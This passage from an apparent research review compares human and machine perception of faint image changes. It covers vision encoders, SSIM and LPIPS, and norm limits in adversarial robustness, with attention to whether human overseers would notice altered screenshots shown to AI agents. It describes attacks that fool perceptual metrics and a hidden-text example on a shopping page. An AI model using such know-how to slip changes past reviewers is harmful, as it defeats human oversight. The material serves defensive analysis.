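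Kumaran and colleagues point out that a model running deterministically gives the same answer every time it sees the same faint pattern, whereas a person's answers vary. The model's detection curve slopes only because the experimenter uses many different images at each level. A 50% detection rate therefore means that the model detects the pattern in half of the images at that level. Someone who finds an image that works could use it repeatedly.

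### What encoders register

One can avoid the wording problem by ignoring the answers and examining the encoder. Cai and colleagues tested 45 vision models this way, including several versions of DINOv2, OpenCLIP and the encoder used by the image generator Stable Diffusion. They gave each network a plain grey image and one containing a faint striped patch, and treated the two sets of output numbers as directions in a space with many dimensions. The angle between the directions stood in for how different the images "looked":

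S = (1/π) × arccos(F₁ · F₂ / (|F₁| |F₂|))

F₁ and F₂ are the two outputs, and S is 0 when they point in the same direction. The researchers chose this measure because it agreed best with human data among those they tried, which slightly biases the results toward finding a resemblance.

No particular angle separates seen from unseen, so Cai and colleagues checked how the angle changes with contrast. They took the contrasts that castleCSF predicts people can just detect, multiplied them by factors from one half to two, and checked whether the angle rose and fell with the factor. A score of 1 means the encoder's response follows human thresholds perfectly across patterns.

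For black-and-white stripes on a plain background, the networks scored between 0.25 and 0.59. Comparing the raw images without a network scored 0.47, and only nine networks did better. This test may be harsh, since ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure designed around human vision, scored only 0.55, though it did much better than the networks in most of the other detection tests. As images got darker, all the networks lost sensitivity faster than people do.

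Agreement was closer for masking, where the best DINOv2 versions scored 0.95 when stripes hid stripes and 0.98 when noise hid them, compared with 0.51 and 0.67 for the raw images. Cai and colleagues suggest that the networks had more opportunity to learn overlapping textures because training photographs are full of them but contain few barely visible patterns on blank backgrounds.

The third kind of test checked whether clearly visible patterns seem equally strong to the networks regardless of how fine they are, as they roughly do to people. Only DINOv2 and OpenCLIP came close. But comparing the raw images without a network did almost as well as the best network, so this result is weak evidence of what the networks learned.

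For a web page, this suggests that human and machine sensitivity differ most on plain areas such as margins. An engineer who knows that people cannot see a faint mark there still knows almost nothing about whether an encoder registers it. But the angle is only a proxy for detection, because the language part might not respond to a large angle or might respond strongly to a small one. Because Cai and colleagues avoided 8-bit images, some of their patterns could never occur in an ordinary screenshot.

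Both studies are old for this field. Cai and colleagues tested encoders from 2021 to 2024, and Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared small chat models from 2023 to 2025. Neither includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Newer papers address related questions. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) mapped which colours encoders treat as nearly identical and found that their sensitivity depends on the direction of the colour change, as it does in humans. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) had commercial models rate visible contrast. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.54 for Claude and Grok, and the lower figure could have been due to chance.

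### When an agent measures pixels with code

An agent that can write programs does not have to rely on its encoder. A few lines of code can read exact pixel values from the full-size image file, before any resizing, and detect a difference of one grey level as reliably as a difference of a hundred. A contrast threshold measured through the encoder therefore does not limit such an agent, provided it has the file and a reason to check.

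Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, tested Gemini 4 Carbon on their benchmark of 200 professional tasks with files such as blueprints, charts and medical images. They ran it with and without the tool that lets it look at images, and it could write code in both cases. Without the tool, its overall score fell by 4.6 percentage points, while its score on GDPval, an earlier set of office tasks, did not change. The agent wrote programs to measure distances between edges and printed pictures as patterns of letters or Braille dots so that it could read them as text.

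On one task, the agent had to judge from a technical drawing whether a workshop could make a machined part. Its score on the harder criteria, which earlier models had not passed reliably, fell from 76.3 to 63.3. One of the two runs without image viewing found both critical features, and the other missed some spacing problems. These runs used 4.6 times as many input tokens.

Another task involved photographs from a road inspection, some of which showed damage that the written log left out. Here the score fell from 86.7 to 14.3. The agent had the brightness values, and the pothole appeared as a dark cluster of characters in its text version of the photograph, but the agent never recognised it. Singh and colleagues picked these two tasks as illustrations and tested only one model this way, so the 4.6-point average is a better guide to the tool's overall effect.

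### What people see and models miss

People can still see many things that models miss. *BabyVision* (2026) contains 388 puzzles that need little language or knowledge. Adults averaged 94.1 on them, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7, below six-year-old children. Gemini 4 has since replaced that model, but GPT-6 Astra's poor counting results on HumanSightBench suggest that the newest models still perform worse than people.

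The weakness is uneven, and models do best on text. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested whether Claude, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 could report which cells of a grid were occupied. Their scores were 34 to 54 percentage points lower when the cells contained filled squares than when they contained text characters. People can see a filled square at least as easily as a letter. So an agent may read every word of a form but misread a row of filled boxes.

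Screens seem to be difficult in general. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, had 25 models describe crowded images and checked the descriptions against more than 10,000 specific facts. The best model scored 70%, and almost all of them did worst on interface screenshots, the kind of image that computer-use agents routinely handle. Missing one essential fact reduces the score for that image to zero, so a score of 70% does not mean that a model missed 30% of the details.

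Enlarging a multimodal model's language component does not reliably improve its perception. Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) studied model families whose members share nearly the same encoder in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*. One task was to match a celebrity's photograph to its restyled version from four options. Human annotators scored above 95%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 78% with the original photographs to 10% with the restyled ones, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the 72B version reached only 32%.

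Blur, however, can have surprisingly little effect on models. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could find a target letter among up to 32 letters. Both still found it after the researcher blurred the letters into smears a few pixels wide.

Borji's *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives a more extreme case of a machine recognising what people cannot. Borji altered small photographs until they looked like coloured noise, choosing changes that kept an image classifier's accuracy at 100%. The only human data came from a pilot with five participants and 260 judgements. Their accuracy was 85% on the unaltered photographs and 8% on the most altered ones, though the second figure rests on just 12 judgements. For much of the analysis, he used other networks in place of people. A second classifier recognised about half of the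 most altered pictures, so much of the remaining signal was specific to the targeted network. The experiment does not show that a commercial agent could read such images.

Anyone checking these pictures would notice the noise at once, but would have no way of telling what the classifier still made of it.

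## Do SSIM and LPIPS match what people can see?

Experiments with observers are slow and expensive, so engineers often compute a score from the original and altered images instead. Two widely used scores, SSIM and LPIPS, agree fairly well with people about which of two visible distortions is worse, but neither reliably predicts whether a person can see a change at all. SSIM responds mostly to fine detail and averages over the whole image, while LPIPS was fitted to people's judgments of which of two distortions is worse.

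### How SSIM works

The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract one from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. The result is the mean squared error. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error in decibels, with higher values for smaller errors:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, showed that images with the same mean squared error can differ greatly in visible quality. They distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways and adjusted each distortion until the mean squared error was 210, a PSNR of about 25 decibels. Some of the results looked almost as good as the original, while others were badly blurred or blocky.

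Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches at the same position in both images. For a patch x in the original and the matching patch y in the altered version, the formula is:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_xμ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

Here μ_x and μ_y are the average pixel values of the two patches. The variances σ_x² and σ_y² measure contrast as how much the pixel values vary within each patch. The covariance σ_xy measures how much the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and structure together.

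The constants prevent erratic results when a patch is nearly black or nearly uniform. For 8-bit images, Wang and colleagues set C₁ to (0.01 × 255)², or about 6.5, and C₂ to (0.03 × 255)², or about 58.5. They call these choices "somewhat arbitrary" but found that the results did not depend much on them.

Suppose somebody adds noise to a flat grey patch by moving each pixel up or down 8 levels at random. The average stays the same, so the brightness term of SSIM equals 1. The original patch has no variance, the noisy one has a variance of 8², or 64, and the covariance is zero. The SSIM score is 58.5/(64 + 58.5), or about 0.48.

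The same noise barely changes the score on a strongly textured patch with a variance of 2,500. The noise raises the variance to 2,564, but the covariance stays at 2,500 because the noise is unrelated to the texture. The score is (5,000 + 58.5)/(5,064 + 58.5), or about 0.99. The score moves in the right direction, since texture also makes noise harder for people to see.

If every pixel of a flat patch at level 128 instead goes up by 8 levels, each pixel changes as much as before, but the score is 0.998. The shift affects only the brightness part of the score, which responds weakly to a change of this size. In the boat example, a uniform shift in brightness scored 0.99, while heavy compression with the same squared error scored 0.69.

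Wang and colleagues intended this, because they were trying to measure quality, and a slightly brighter photograph is still a good photograph. A version of the boat with stretched contrast scored 0.92, even though they describe its difference from the original as "easily discerned". They also see an advantage in not relying on threshold experiments, because those use simple patterns near the limit of visibility, while most image processing involves complex pictures and larger errors. In their own test, viewers rated 344 compressed images on a scale from bad to excellent, but did not have to say whether a difference was visible. SSIM predicted the ratings better than the other measures tested.

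### How averaging hides a small change

To score a whole image, Wang and colleagues move an 11 × 11 pixel window across it one pixel at a time, giving most weight to pixels near the window's centre. They then average the local scores, weighting them equally.

The average can stay high despite a conspicuous change. If an alteration covers 1% of an image, and the local score is 0.5 there and 1 everywhere else, the image scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.995. Even if the local score there were zero, the image would score 0.99. On the 3,840 × 2,160 screenshot of the shopping page, 1% is an area of about 600 × 138 pixels, enough for seven lines of small print.

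The local scores form a map of the image, and such a change would stand out on it. Wang and colleagues suggest that some applications could weight parts of the map differently, for instance according to where people tend to look. Papers usually report an average, but a security engineer would probably also want the lowest score on the map.

### How LPIPS works

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, started from the observation that image classifiers learn features that are also useful for comparing pictures. Their measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), takes the following steps:

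1. Run both images through a trained neural network, such as AlexNet or VGG, two early image classifiers.
2. Record the network's internal activity at several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers, one for each feature that the layer computes, such as an edge at a certain angle.
3. Rescale each list to a length of 1.
4. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
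5. Average over all positions in a layer and add the layers together.

*Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2022) describes the third step as channel-wise unit normalisation. With features f that have gone through it, the formula that Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, give for the distance between images x and x₀ becomes:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗₚ(x) − fₗₚ(x₀))‖²

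The sums run over layers l and positions p, Nₗ is the number of positions in layer l, and wₗ holds that layer's weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number.

Rescaling makes LPIPS sensitive to the balance among features but not to their overall strength. In a layer with only two features, values of 3 and 4 in the original rescale to 0.6 and 0.8. If both values double to 6 and 8, they still rescale to 0.6 and 0.8, so the distance at that position is zero. If they change to 4 and 3, they rescale to 0.8 and 0.6, and the distance is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, before weighting.

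LPIPS also averages over positions, so it dilutes a small change in a large picture much as SSIM does. Zhang and colleagues developed LPIPS on patches of 64 × 64 pixels, where this dilution matters less. A patch of that size covers less than 0.05% of the example screenshot.

### "Which is closer?" and "Can you see it?"

The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 answers from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw an original patch and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, compression, shifts in position and the typical faults of image-generating networks. The workers took about three seconds per answer and used their own screens, so the researchers did not control brightness or viewing distance. During training, a small extra network predicted each worker's choice from the two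 LPIPS distances, and the researchers adjusted the weights to improve the predictions.

LPIPS predicts these choices better than SSIM. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports that the AlexNet version of LPIPS scored 69.8% on Zhang and colleagues' test data, while SSIM scored 63.1%, no better than plain pixel error at 63.2%. People often disagreed about these patches. When all five workers made the same choice, LPIPS agreed with them 92.4% of the time and SSIM 80.8%.

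A person can say which of two distorted patches is closer to the original when both distortions are obvious, and can guess when both are invisible, so the answers do not show when a distortion becomes visible. Zhang and colleagues recognised the related weakness that workers could decide for themselves what kind of similarity mattered, such as colour or sharpness.

They therefore ran a second test in which each question had a correct answer. Workers saw the original for one second and, after a quarter-second blank gap, the distorted version for one second, then said whether the two were the same. This test is much closer to the question about overseers, but it produced only about 28,800 answers, three for each pair, which the researchers used to check LPIPS, not to train it.

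Even this test does not give a cutoff. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains that researchers score a measure by how well it ranks the pairs from most to least similar. Multiplying every LPIPS distance by ten would leave the ranking unchanged, so a good score does not show whether changes become visible at 0.05 or at 0.5. LPIPS is also not always the best at ranking. On one subset of the same-or-different data, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) reports 55.9% for a method that uses no training data and 46.9% for LPIPS.

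### Testing 34 measures against human thresholds

Hammou and colleagues tested 34 measures of image and video quality in much the same way that Cai and colleagues tested encoders. In the contrast detection test, each measure compared a plain grey image with one that contained a faint striped patch. The alignment score is again 1 if, across patterns, a measure's output perfectly follows the human thresholds that castleCSF predicts.

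Two further tests covered masking. The original already contained either stripes or random noise, and the altered version contained the same background plus a striped patch. Here Hammou and colleagues compared the measures with thresholds from published experiments on people. These are the alignment scores for some of the best-known measures:

| Measure | Detection on plain grey | Masking by stripes | Masking by noise |
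|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.469 |
| SSIM | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.569 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.682 | 0.559 | 0.535 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.393 | 0.879 | 0.839 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 0.291 | 0.616 | 0.903 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.695 | 0.861 | 0.897 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.890 | 0.701 | 0.570 |

SSIM did far worse on plain grey than PSNR, which ignores how fine a pattern is. Hammou and colleagues found that SSIM responds most to very fine patterns, while people are most sensitive to patterns of 2 to 4 cycles per degree. This is largely due to the size of SSIM's window. At the 60 pixels per degree they assumed, one cycle of the patterns people see best is 15 to 30 pixels wide, but SSIM gives most of the weight to the middle 7 pixels or so of its window. In an area that small, a broad stripe looks much like a uniform shift in brightness, which hardly lowers the score.

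MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version of SSIM, repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the image, so that broad patterns eventually fit inside the window. Its alignment on plain grey is eleven times as high as SSIM's. Researchers who report SSIM could easily switch to MS-SSIM.

The texture that raised SSIM's score from 0.48 to 0.99 in the earlier example was very strong. Masking in people begins at much lower contrasts, where the constant C₂ dominates the SSIM formula, so SSIM's masking scores are low. On a mid-grey background, stripes with 10% contrast have a variance of about 17, compared with 58.5 for C₂. By a rough calculation, adding these stripes lets a signal be 1.3 times as strong for the same SSIM score, but in measurements by Tim Meese and colleagues they raised human thresholds by a factor of about 2.5.

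LPIPS was among the best measures at predicting masking, despite having no training on masking data. The AlexNet version also reproduced the effect where a faint background can make a pattern easier to detect, but at higher contrasts than in people. On plain grey, its sensitivity peaked at a different spatial frequency from people's. LPIPS is therefore a more plausible guide to what people can see in textured areas, such as a knitted jumper, than in plain ones, such as a white margin.

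ColorVideoVDP did best on plain grey, but it is built on castleCSF, so this test partly compares castleCSF with itself. The score also depends on the details of the patterns, since ColorVideoVDP reached only 0.55 in the similar test by Cai and colleagues, which used black-and-white stripes. HDR-VDP-3 scored at least 0.695 in every column, while every other measure in the table fell below 0.6 in at least one. ColorVideoVDP and HDR-VDP-3 are both visual difference predictors, which researchers have calibrated partly with data from vision experiments. They also take the display's brightness and resolution as inputs. SSIM and LPIPS receive only pixel values, so they give the same images the same score on a phone in sunlight and on a large monitor in a dark room.

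Hammou and colleagues also tested video measures with a disc that flickered at different rates. People are most sensitive to flicker at about 8 cycles per second, and only ColorVideoVDP and the related FovVideoVDP predicted human sensitivity reasonably well. Another test used high-contrast patterns. People tend to see fine and coarse patterns as about equally strong at high contrast, but none of the measures reproduced this. A similar test across colours showed that LPIPS generally exaggerates differences in colour.

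### How people rated adversarial images

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked people about images altered by actual attacks on neural networks, which are very different from stripes on a grey background. They altered each of twelve photographs with six well-known attacks on an image classifier, at five strengths per attack, which gave 360 adversarial images.

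Eighteen people in a laboratory with controlled lighting rated the damage to each altered image from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). They knew that the original was always on the left and the altered version on the right. Fezza and colleagues then compared the average ratings with fifteen quality measures, though not LPIPS, and with three simple measures of pixel change common in research on attacks. L₀ is the number of altered pixels, L₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L∞ is the largest change to any pixel.

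| Measure | Correlation with ratings after fitting a curve | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L₂ | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L₀ | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

The best measure was MAD ("most apparent distortion"). Fezza and colleagues conclude that the three pixel counts are unsuitable and that quality measures should replace them. The evidence is strong against L∞, the count used for limits such as 8/255, but much weaker against L₂, which ranked the images slightly better than SSIM did. For images of the same size, PSNR is L₂ on a different scale, so the two rank the images equally well. They differ in the first column because the fitted curve suited one scale better than the other.

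The high correlations are also weak evidence of how well a measure predicts thresholds. Fezza and colleagues chose attack strengths that ranged from invisible to very annoying, and a measure can achieve a high correlation by separating mild damage from severe damage. MAD, which performed best here, scored only 0.125 for detection on plain grey in the tests by Hammou and colleagues, and SSIM fell from 0.936 to 0.062. The two studies used different images, but the contrast suggests that a measure that ranks damage very well can still be very poor at predicting when people first notice it.

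Many images were rated between 4.5 and 5, mostly because one of the attacks, Deepfool, makes changes that are often undetectable. A researcher could use these images to look for the point at which viewers stop choosing "imperceptible". However, the viewers saw the original beside the altered image and knew which was which, so they would notice smaller changes than an overseer who sees a single page.

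### How small changes can mislead the scores

LPIPS depends on a neural network, and adversarial examples work on neural networks. Ghildyal and Liu tested whether a tiny perturbation could change which of two distorted patches a measure ranks as closer to the original. They used 12,227 sets of patches on which all the human judges had agreed, and altered the patch the measure had ranked as closer until the ranking reversed.

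One common attack adjusts pixels in many small steps. Limited here to changing each pixel by at most about 4 levels, it reversed 78% of the correct rankings by the AlexNet version of LPIPS and 54% of those by SSIM. It reversed only 24% for plain pixel error and 21% for DISTS, another measure based on a neural network. Changing a single pixel reversed 82% of the LPIPS rankings but only 18% of SSIM's.

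Ghildyal and Liu assume that people would not have changed their answers. They looked at the altered patches themselves and judged the changes imperceptible, but did not ask observers. The assumption is reasonable for changes of up to 4 levels spread over a patch. It is less convincing for the single-pixel change, which could be visible as a dot if the pixel's colour differed strongly from its surroundings.

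Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked LPIPS more directly. They searched for changes that would maximize an image's LPIPS distance from the original without changing any pixel by more than 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 levels. Nearly every image ended up with a distance above 0.5, which they take from earlier work as the point at which people can see a difference. They conclude that the attack made LPIPS overstate the difference, since they regard changes of this size as nearly imperceptible. But 13 levels of noise can be visible in a smooth area such as a clear sky, so some of the high distances may have been justified. The study had no human observers, who would have been needed to settle this.

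Their response, R-LPIPS, uses adversarial training. At each training step, an attack alters one of the two distorted patches to make the metric mispredict the worker's choice, and training then adjusts the weights to correct the prediction. For patches distorted by neural networks, an attack of up to 8/255 on one patch lowered LPIPS's score from 83.5% to 70.0% and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 75.2%. Without an attack, R-LPIPS scored lower than LPIPS on ordinary distortions such as blur and noise (70.9% compared with 74.6%). R-LPIPS is therefore more robust to attacks, but they still change many of its rankings.

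*LipSim* (2023) offers a similarity measure with a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image cannot move the score very far. This guarantee does not establish that the score matches what people see. Its evaluation used people's judgments of which of two pictures is closer to a reference, because the same-or-different judgments for its dataset were not yet public.

For human oversight, the more dangerous error is assigning a large distance to a change that people cannot see. If a threat model assumes that reviewers will notice any change above a certain LPIPS distance, an attacker can try to make changes that exceed that distance but are invisible to reviewers. Human review would then be wrongly counted as a safeguard against those changes.

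### Where the cutoffs come from

Some papers treat a change as invisible if SSIM is above 0.985 and PSNR is above 40 decibels. Nakajima, Maeda and colleagues (2025) apply both cutoffs in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples*. To protect CLIP, a model that links images and text, from attacks, they used brain activity recorded from people who had looked at unaltered photographs. They therefore had to assume that the attacked versions would have produced the same activity. To support this assumption, they report an average PSNR between 43.3 and 44.6 decibels and an average SSIM between 0.985 and 0.989 across four attacks of up to 2/255.

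They credit the cutoffs to an earlier study. This is apparently a 2013 workshop paper by Ponomarenko and colleagues on choosing how strongly to compress an image, since their reference list has no other work on visual quality. Compression tends to remove detail that people would hardly miss, whereas an adversarial attack adds whatever pattern affects the model, possibly in a smooth area where nothing masks it.

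Any image within the 2/255 limit passes the PSNR check, which has a cutoff of 40 decibels. If no pixel changes by more than 2 levels, the mean squared error is at most 4 and PSNR is at least 42.1 decibels. An image within the limit can still fail the SSIM check. The attack with the lowest average SSIM only just reached 0.985, so some of its images were probably below the cutoff.

*Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm* (Flynn, Ward and colleagues, 2013) gives some direct evidence about SSIM from a small experiment. The researchers compressed six black-and-white pictures to set SSIM values between 0.82 and 0.999. Thirty people compared the compressed pictures online with the originals, side by side, and chose "identical" or "different". The lowest SSIM value at which at least half the participants chose "identical" was 0.92 for two pictures and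 0.96 for the other four.

By this standard, 0.985 looks cautious for compressed pictures. However, the standard allows up to half of the participants to see the difference. At an SSIM of 0.98, between 4% and 36% of participants still chose "different", depending on the picture. Some of these answers may have been false alarms, but the instructions told people to choose "identical" if they were unsure, so some who chose it may have correctly suspected a difference. Flynn and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot, and it is too small to support a threshold with three decimal places.

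The SSIM formula also gives reason to doubt a single cutoff. Random noise of just one level on a flat patch scores 0.983 and fails, while noise of 8 levels on the strongly textured patch scores 0.988 and passes. The brightened boat photograph passes at 0.99, although its pixels changed by about 14 levels. The score also depends on the software. In their own tests, Wang and colleagues first averaged each image over 2 × 2 pixel blocks and halved its size. This reduces the variance of the 8-level noise from 64 to 16 and raises the score on a flat patch from 0.48 to 0.79. Two researchers can therefore report quite different scores for the same pair of images if only one of them includes this step.

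Both cutoffs are even less reliable for a full screenshot, because each metric averages over the whole image. Suppose someone adds "Runs small, order one size up" to a blank part of the shopping page, in solid black letters 12 pixels tall. The letters and the area around them cover less than 0.1% of the page, so SSIM stays above 0.999 even if the local score is zero. If the letters contain 800 black pixels, a generous estimate for two dozen letters, PSNR is 40.2 decibels. The page passes both tests for an invisible change, but anyone who looks at that part of the screen can read the sentence.

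## How has adversarial robustness research defined "imperceptible"?

A model is adversarially robust if it still gives the right answers after someone has altered its inputs to mislead it. Researchers usually limit how far pixel values may change, and many describe changes within that limit as imperceptible. The limit makes training and testing manageable, but experiments with human viewers show that it poorly predicts what people can see.

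### Measuring a change with Lp norms

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the usual definition. An altered image x̂ is an adversarial example if a classifier F puts the original x in the correct class c, puts x̂ in a different class, and the distance D between the two images stays within a limit ε:

F(x) = c, F(x̂) ≠ c, D(x, x̂) ≤ ε

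The distance is usually an Lp norm, which combines the changes to all the pixel values into one number:

‖x − x̂‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

Suppose an image has four pixel values, and someone changes one by 3 levels and another by 4. The L₁ norm of the change is 3 + 4, or 7. The L₂ norm is the square root of 9 + 16, or 5, and the L₃ norm is the cube root of 27 + 64, or about 4.5. As p increases, the Lₚ norm approaches the L∞ norm, which is the largest single change, 4. The L₀ norm counts the altered values, so it is 2.

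Different norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an L∞ norm of 8 and an L₂ norm of about 3,104. Changing a single value by 128 levels gives 128 in both norms. The single-value change is therefore 16 times as large as the whole-image change under L∞, but about 1/24 as large under L₂.

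### How 8/255 became a convention

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the early use of L∞ to a 2014 argument by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that digital devices do not register changes below a certain size. The paper calls the choice of L∞ "reasonable but arbitrary" and points out that the number of changed pixels also matters to human observers. Rounding pixel values to 256 levels removes only changes of less than half a level, so it cannot justify a limit of 8 levels.

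Benchmarks helped make the number standard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of robust classifiers, with a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A ranking needs the same limit for every entry, so researchers have a practical reason to keep using it. Croce and colleagues took their limits from earlier researchers, who had chosen them so that an image's correct label should stay the same, which is a weaker requirement than invisibility.

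Few researchers supported their use of pixel norms with evidence about human vision. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu et al., 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. Half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

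Some changes within 8/255 are easy to see. For example, the limit allows stripes that alternate between 8 levels above and 8 levels below a plain mid-grey background, which have a Michelson contrast of about 13% on a standard display. That is six times the contrast the least sensitive observer in May and Solomon's compilation needed to detect stripes on a blank background.

### What the limit is for

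The main use of the limit is in adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective in this form, with ε set to 8/255:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label and δ is the change to its pixels. L measures the error of the network f, whose weights are θ. The inner part searches for the allowed change that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error on average (E) over the training images. A computer can instantly check whether a change is within an L∞ limit, but nobody could ask a person at every step of training whether the change is visible.

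A precise limit also makes claims about robustness testable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Testing with attacks gives an upper bound on this share, because a better attack might find more errors. Certification gives a lower bound by proving that no allowed change can alter the answer. Such a proof needs an exact description of the allowed changes, and nobody has one that covers every change people cannot see.

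The limit also saves researchers from asking people to label every altered image. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a norm lets them apply a known label to nearby images, and that some norms do this better than others. In its examples of handwritten digits, two different digits were closer by L₀, L₁ and L₂ than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. L∞ avoids this mistake. In the pair of different digits closest by L₁, at least one pixel differed by 99.6% of the brightness range, so no change within a small L∞ limit could turn one digit into the other.

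This argument for L∞ concerns labels, not whether anyone can see the change. But *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes norms as the de facto standard and says that in image research they also serve as a surrogate for human perception. In one paper, a limit of 8/255 can therefore mean that the label should stay the same, and in another that people cannot see the change.

### Images within a limit that people misread

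Sharif and colleagues tested whether people still recognise images that stay within such limits. They asked 399 people in the United States to label 25 small images each, choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, another saw versions designed to mislead a neural network, and a third saw versions designed to mislead people as well. The two altered versions were about equally far from the original by the norm being tested. In this table, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the percentages are the participants' average accuracy.

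| Norm and size of change | Images | Unaltered | Designed to mislead the network | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₀, just under 5% of pixels | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L₂, 6 | Photographs 32 pixels wide | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 | Photographs 32 pixels wide | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A team member edited the digits by hand for the L₀ test. For the photographs, a program searched for changes that lowered SSIM while staying at the chosen distance.

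The study shows that a small norm does not guarantee that people see the same thing, but it did not test the limits commonly used today. Its L∞ change of 0.1 is more than three times the usual limit of 8/255, and its L₂ distance of 6 is twelve times the limit that RobustBench uses for photographs of this size. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people with smaller changes.

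Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, and they project that accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power researchers use. To find out why, they asked people to label attacked images that had fooled the classifier. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture showed a horse.

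So for some images, the 8/255 limit does not even keep the label the same. The 10% estimate probably does not apply to large photographs or screenshots, because it comes from images 32 pixels wide, which have little detail to begin with, and from attacks on a robustly trained network. According to earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite, attacks on such networks are more likely to fool people as well.

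Norms can also greatly overstate how visible a change is. Sharif and colleagues describe tiny photographs that looked almost the same after being slightly rotated and shifted, although at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values had changed, some by 87% of the brightness range or more. SSIM was no better. One of these pairs scored only 0.36, while two portraits with different people's faces scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for a portrait and a noisy copy of it.

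### Adjusting a change until it is visible

People can notice a change to a picture long before they mislabel it. Sen and colleagues therefore measured when changes become visible. They enrolled 68 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed answers from the 42 who passed all four attention checks, in which heavy noise suddenly appeared at the twentieth step.

Each participant saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, all 299 pixels wide. Each press of an arrow key strengthened a change to the photograph by one step, and participants stopped when they could just notice a difference. They could go back to the original at any time.

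Most of the changes moved a chosen number of pixel values, s, by the same amount, a. The Lp norm of such a change is a × s^(1/p), so two changes with the same s have equal norms for every p whenever a is equal. If any Lp norm matched human vision, people would notice both changes at the same value of a.

In Sen and colleagues' study, the location of a change affected how easily participants noticed it. When 288 red values changed around a cat's eyes, the median participant noticed at 37 levels. When the same number changed at scattered points, it took 62 levels. On a picture of a panda, a change to a central square became visible at 6 levels, while a change to the whole picture took 9.5. Under most norms, the change to the whole picture should have been visible first, and under L∞ there should have been no difference. Sen and colleagues suspect that the panda's black and white fur made the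 edges of the square stand out. Many participants never noticed a change of 128 levels to a single red value.

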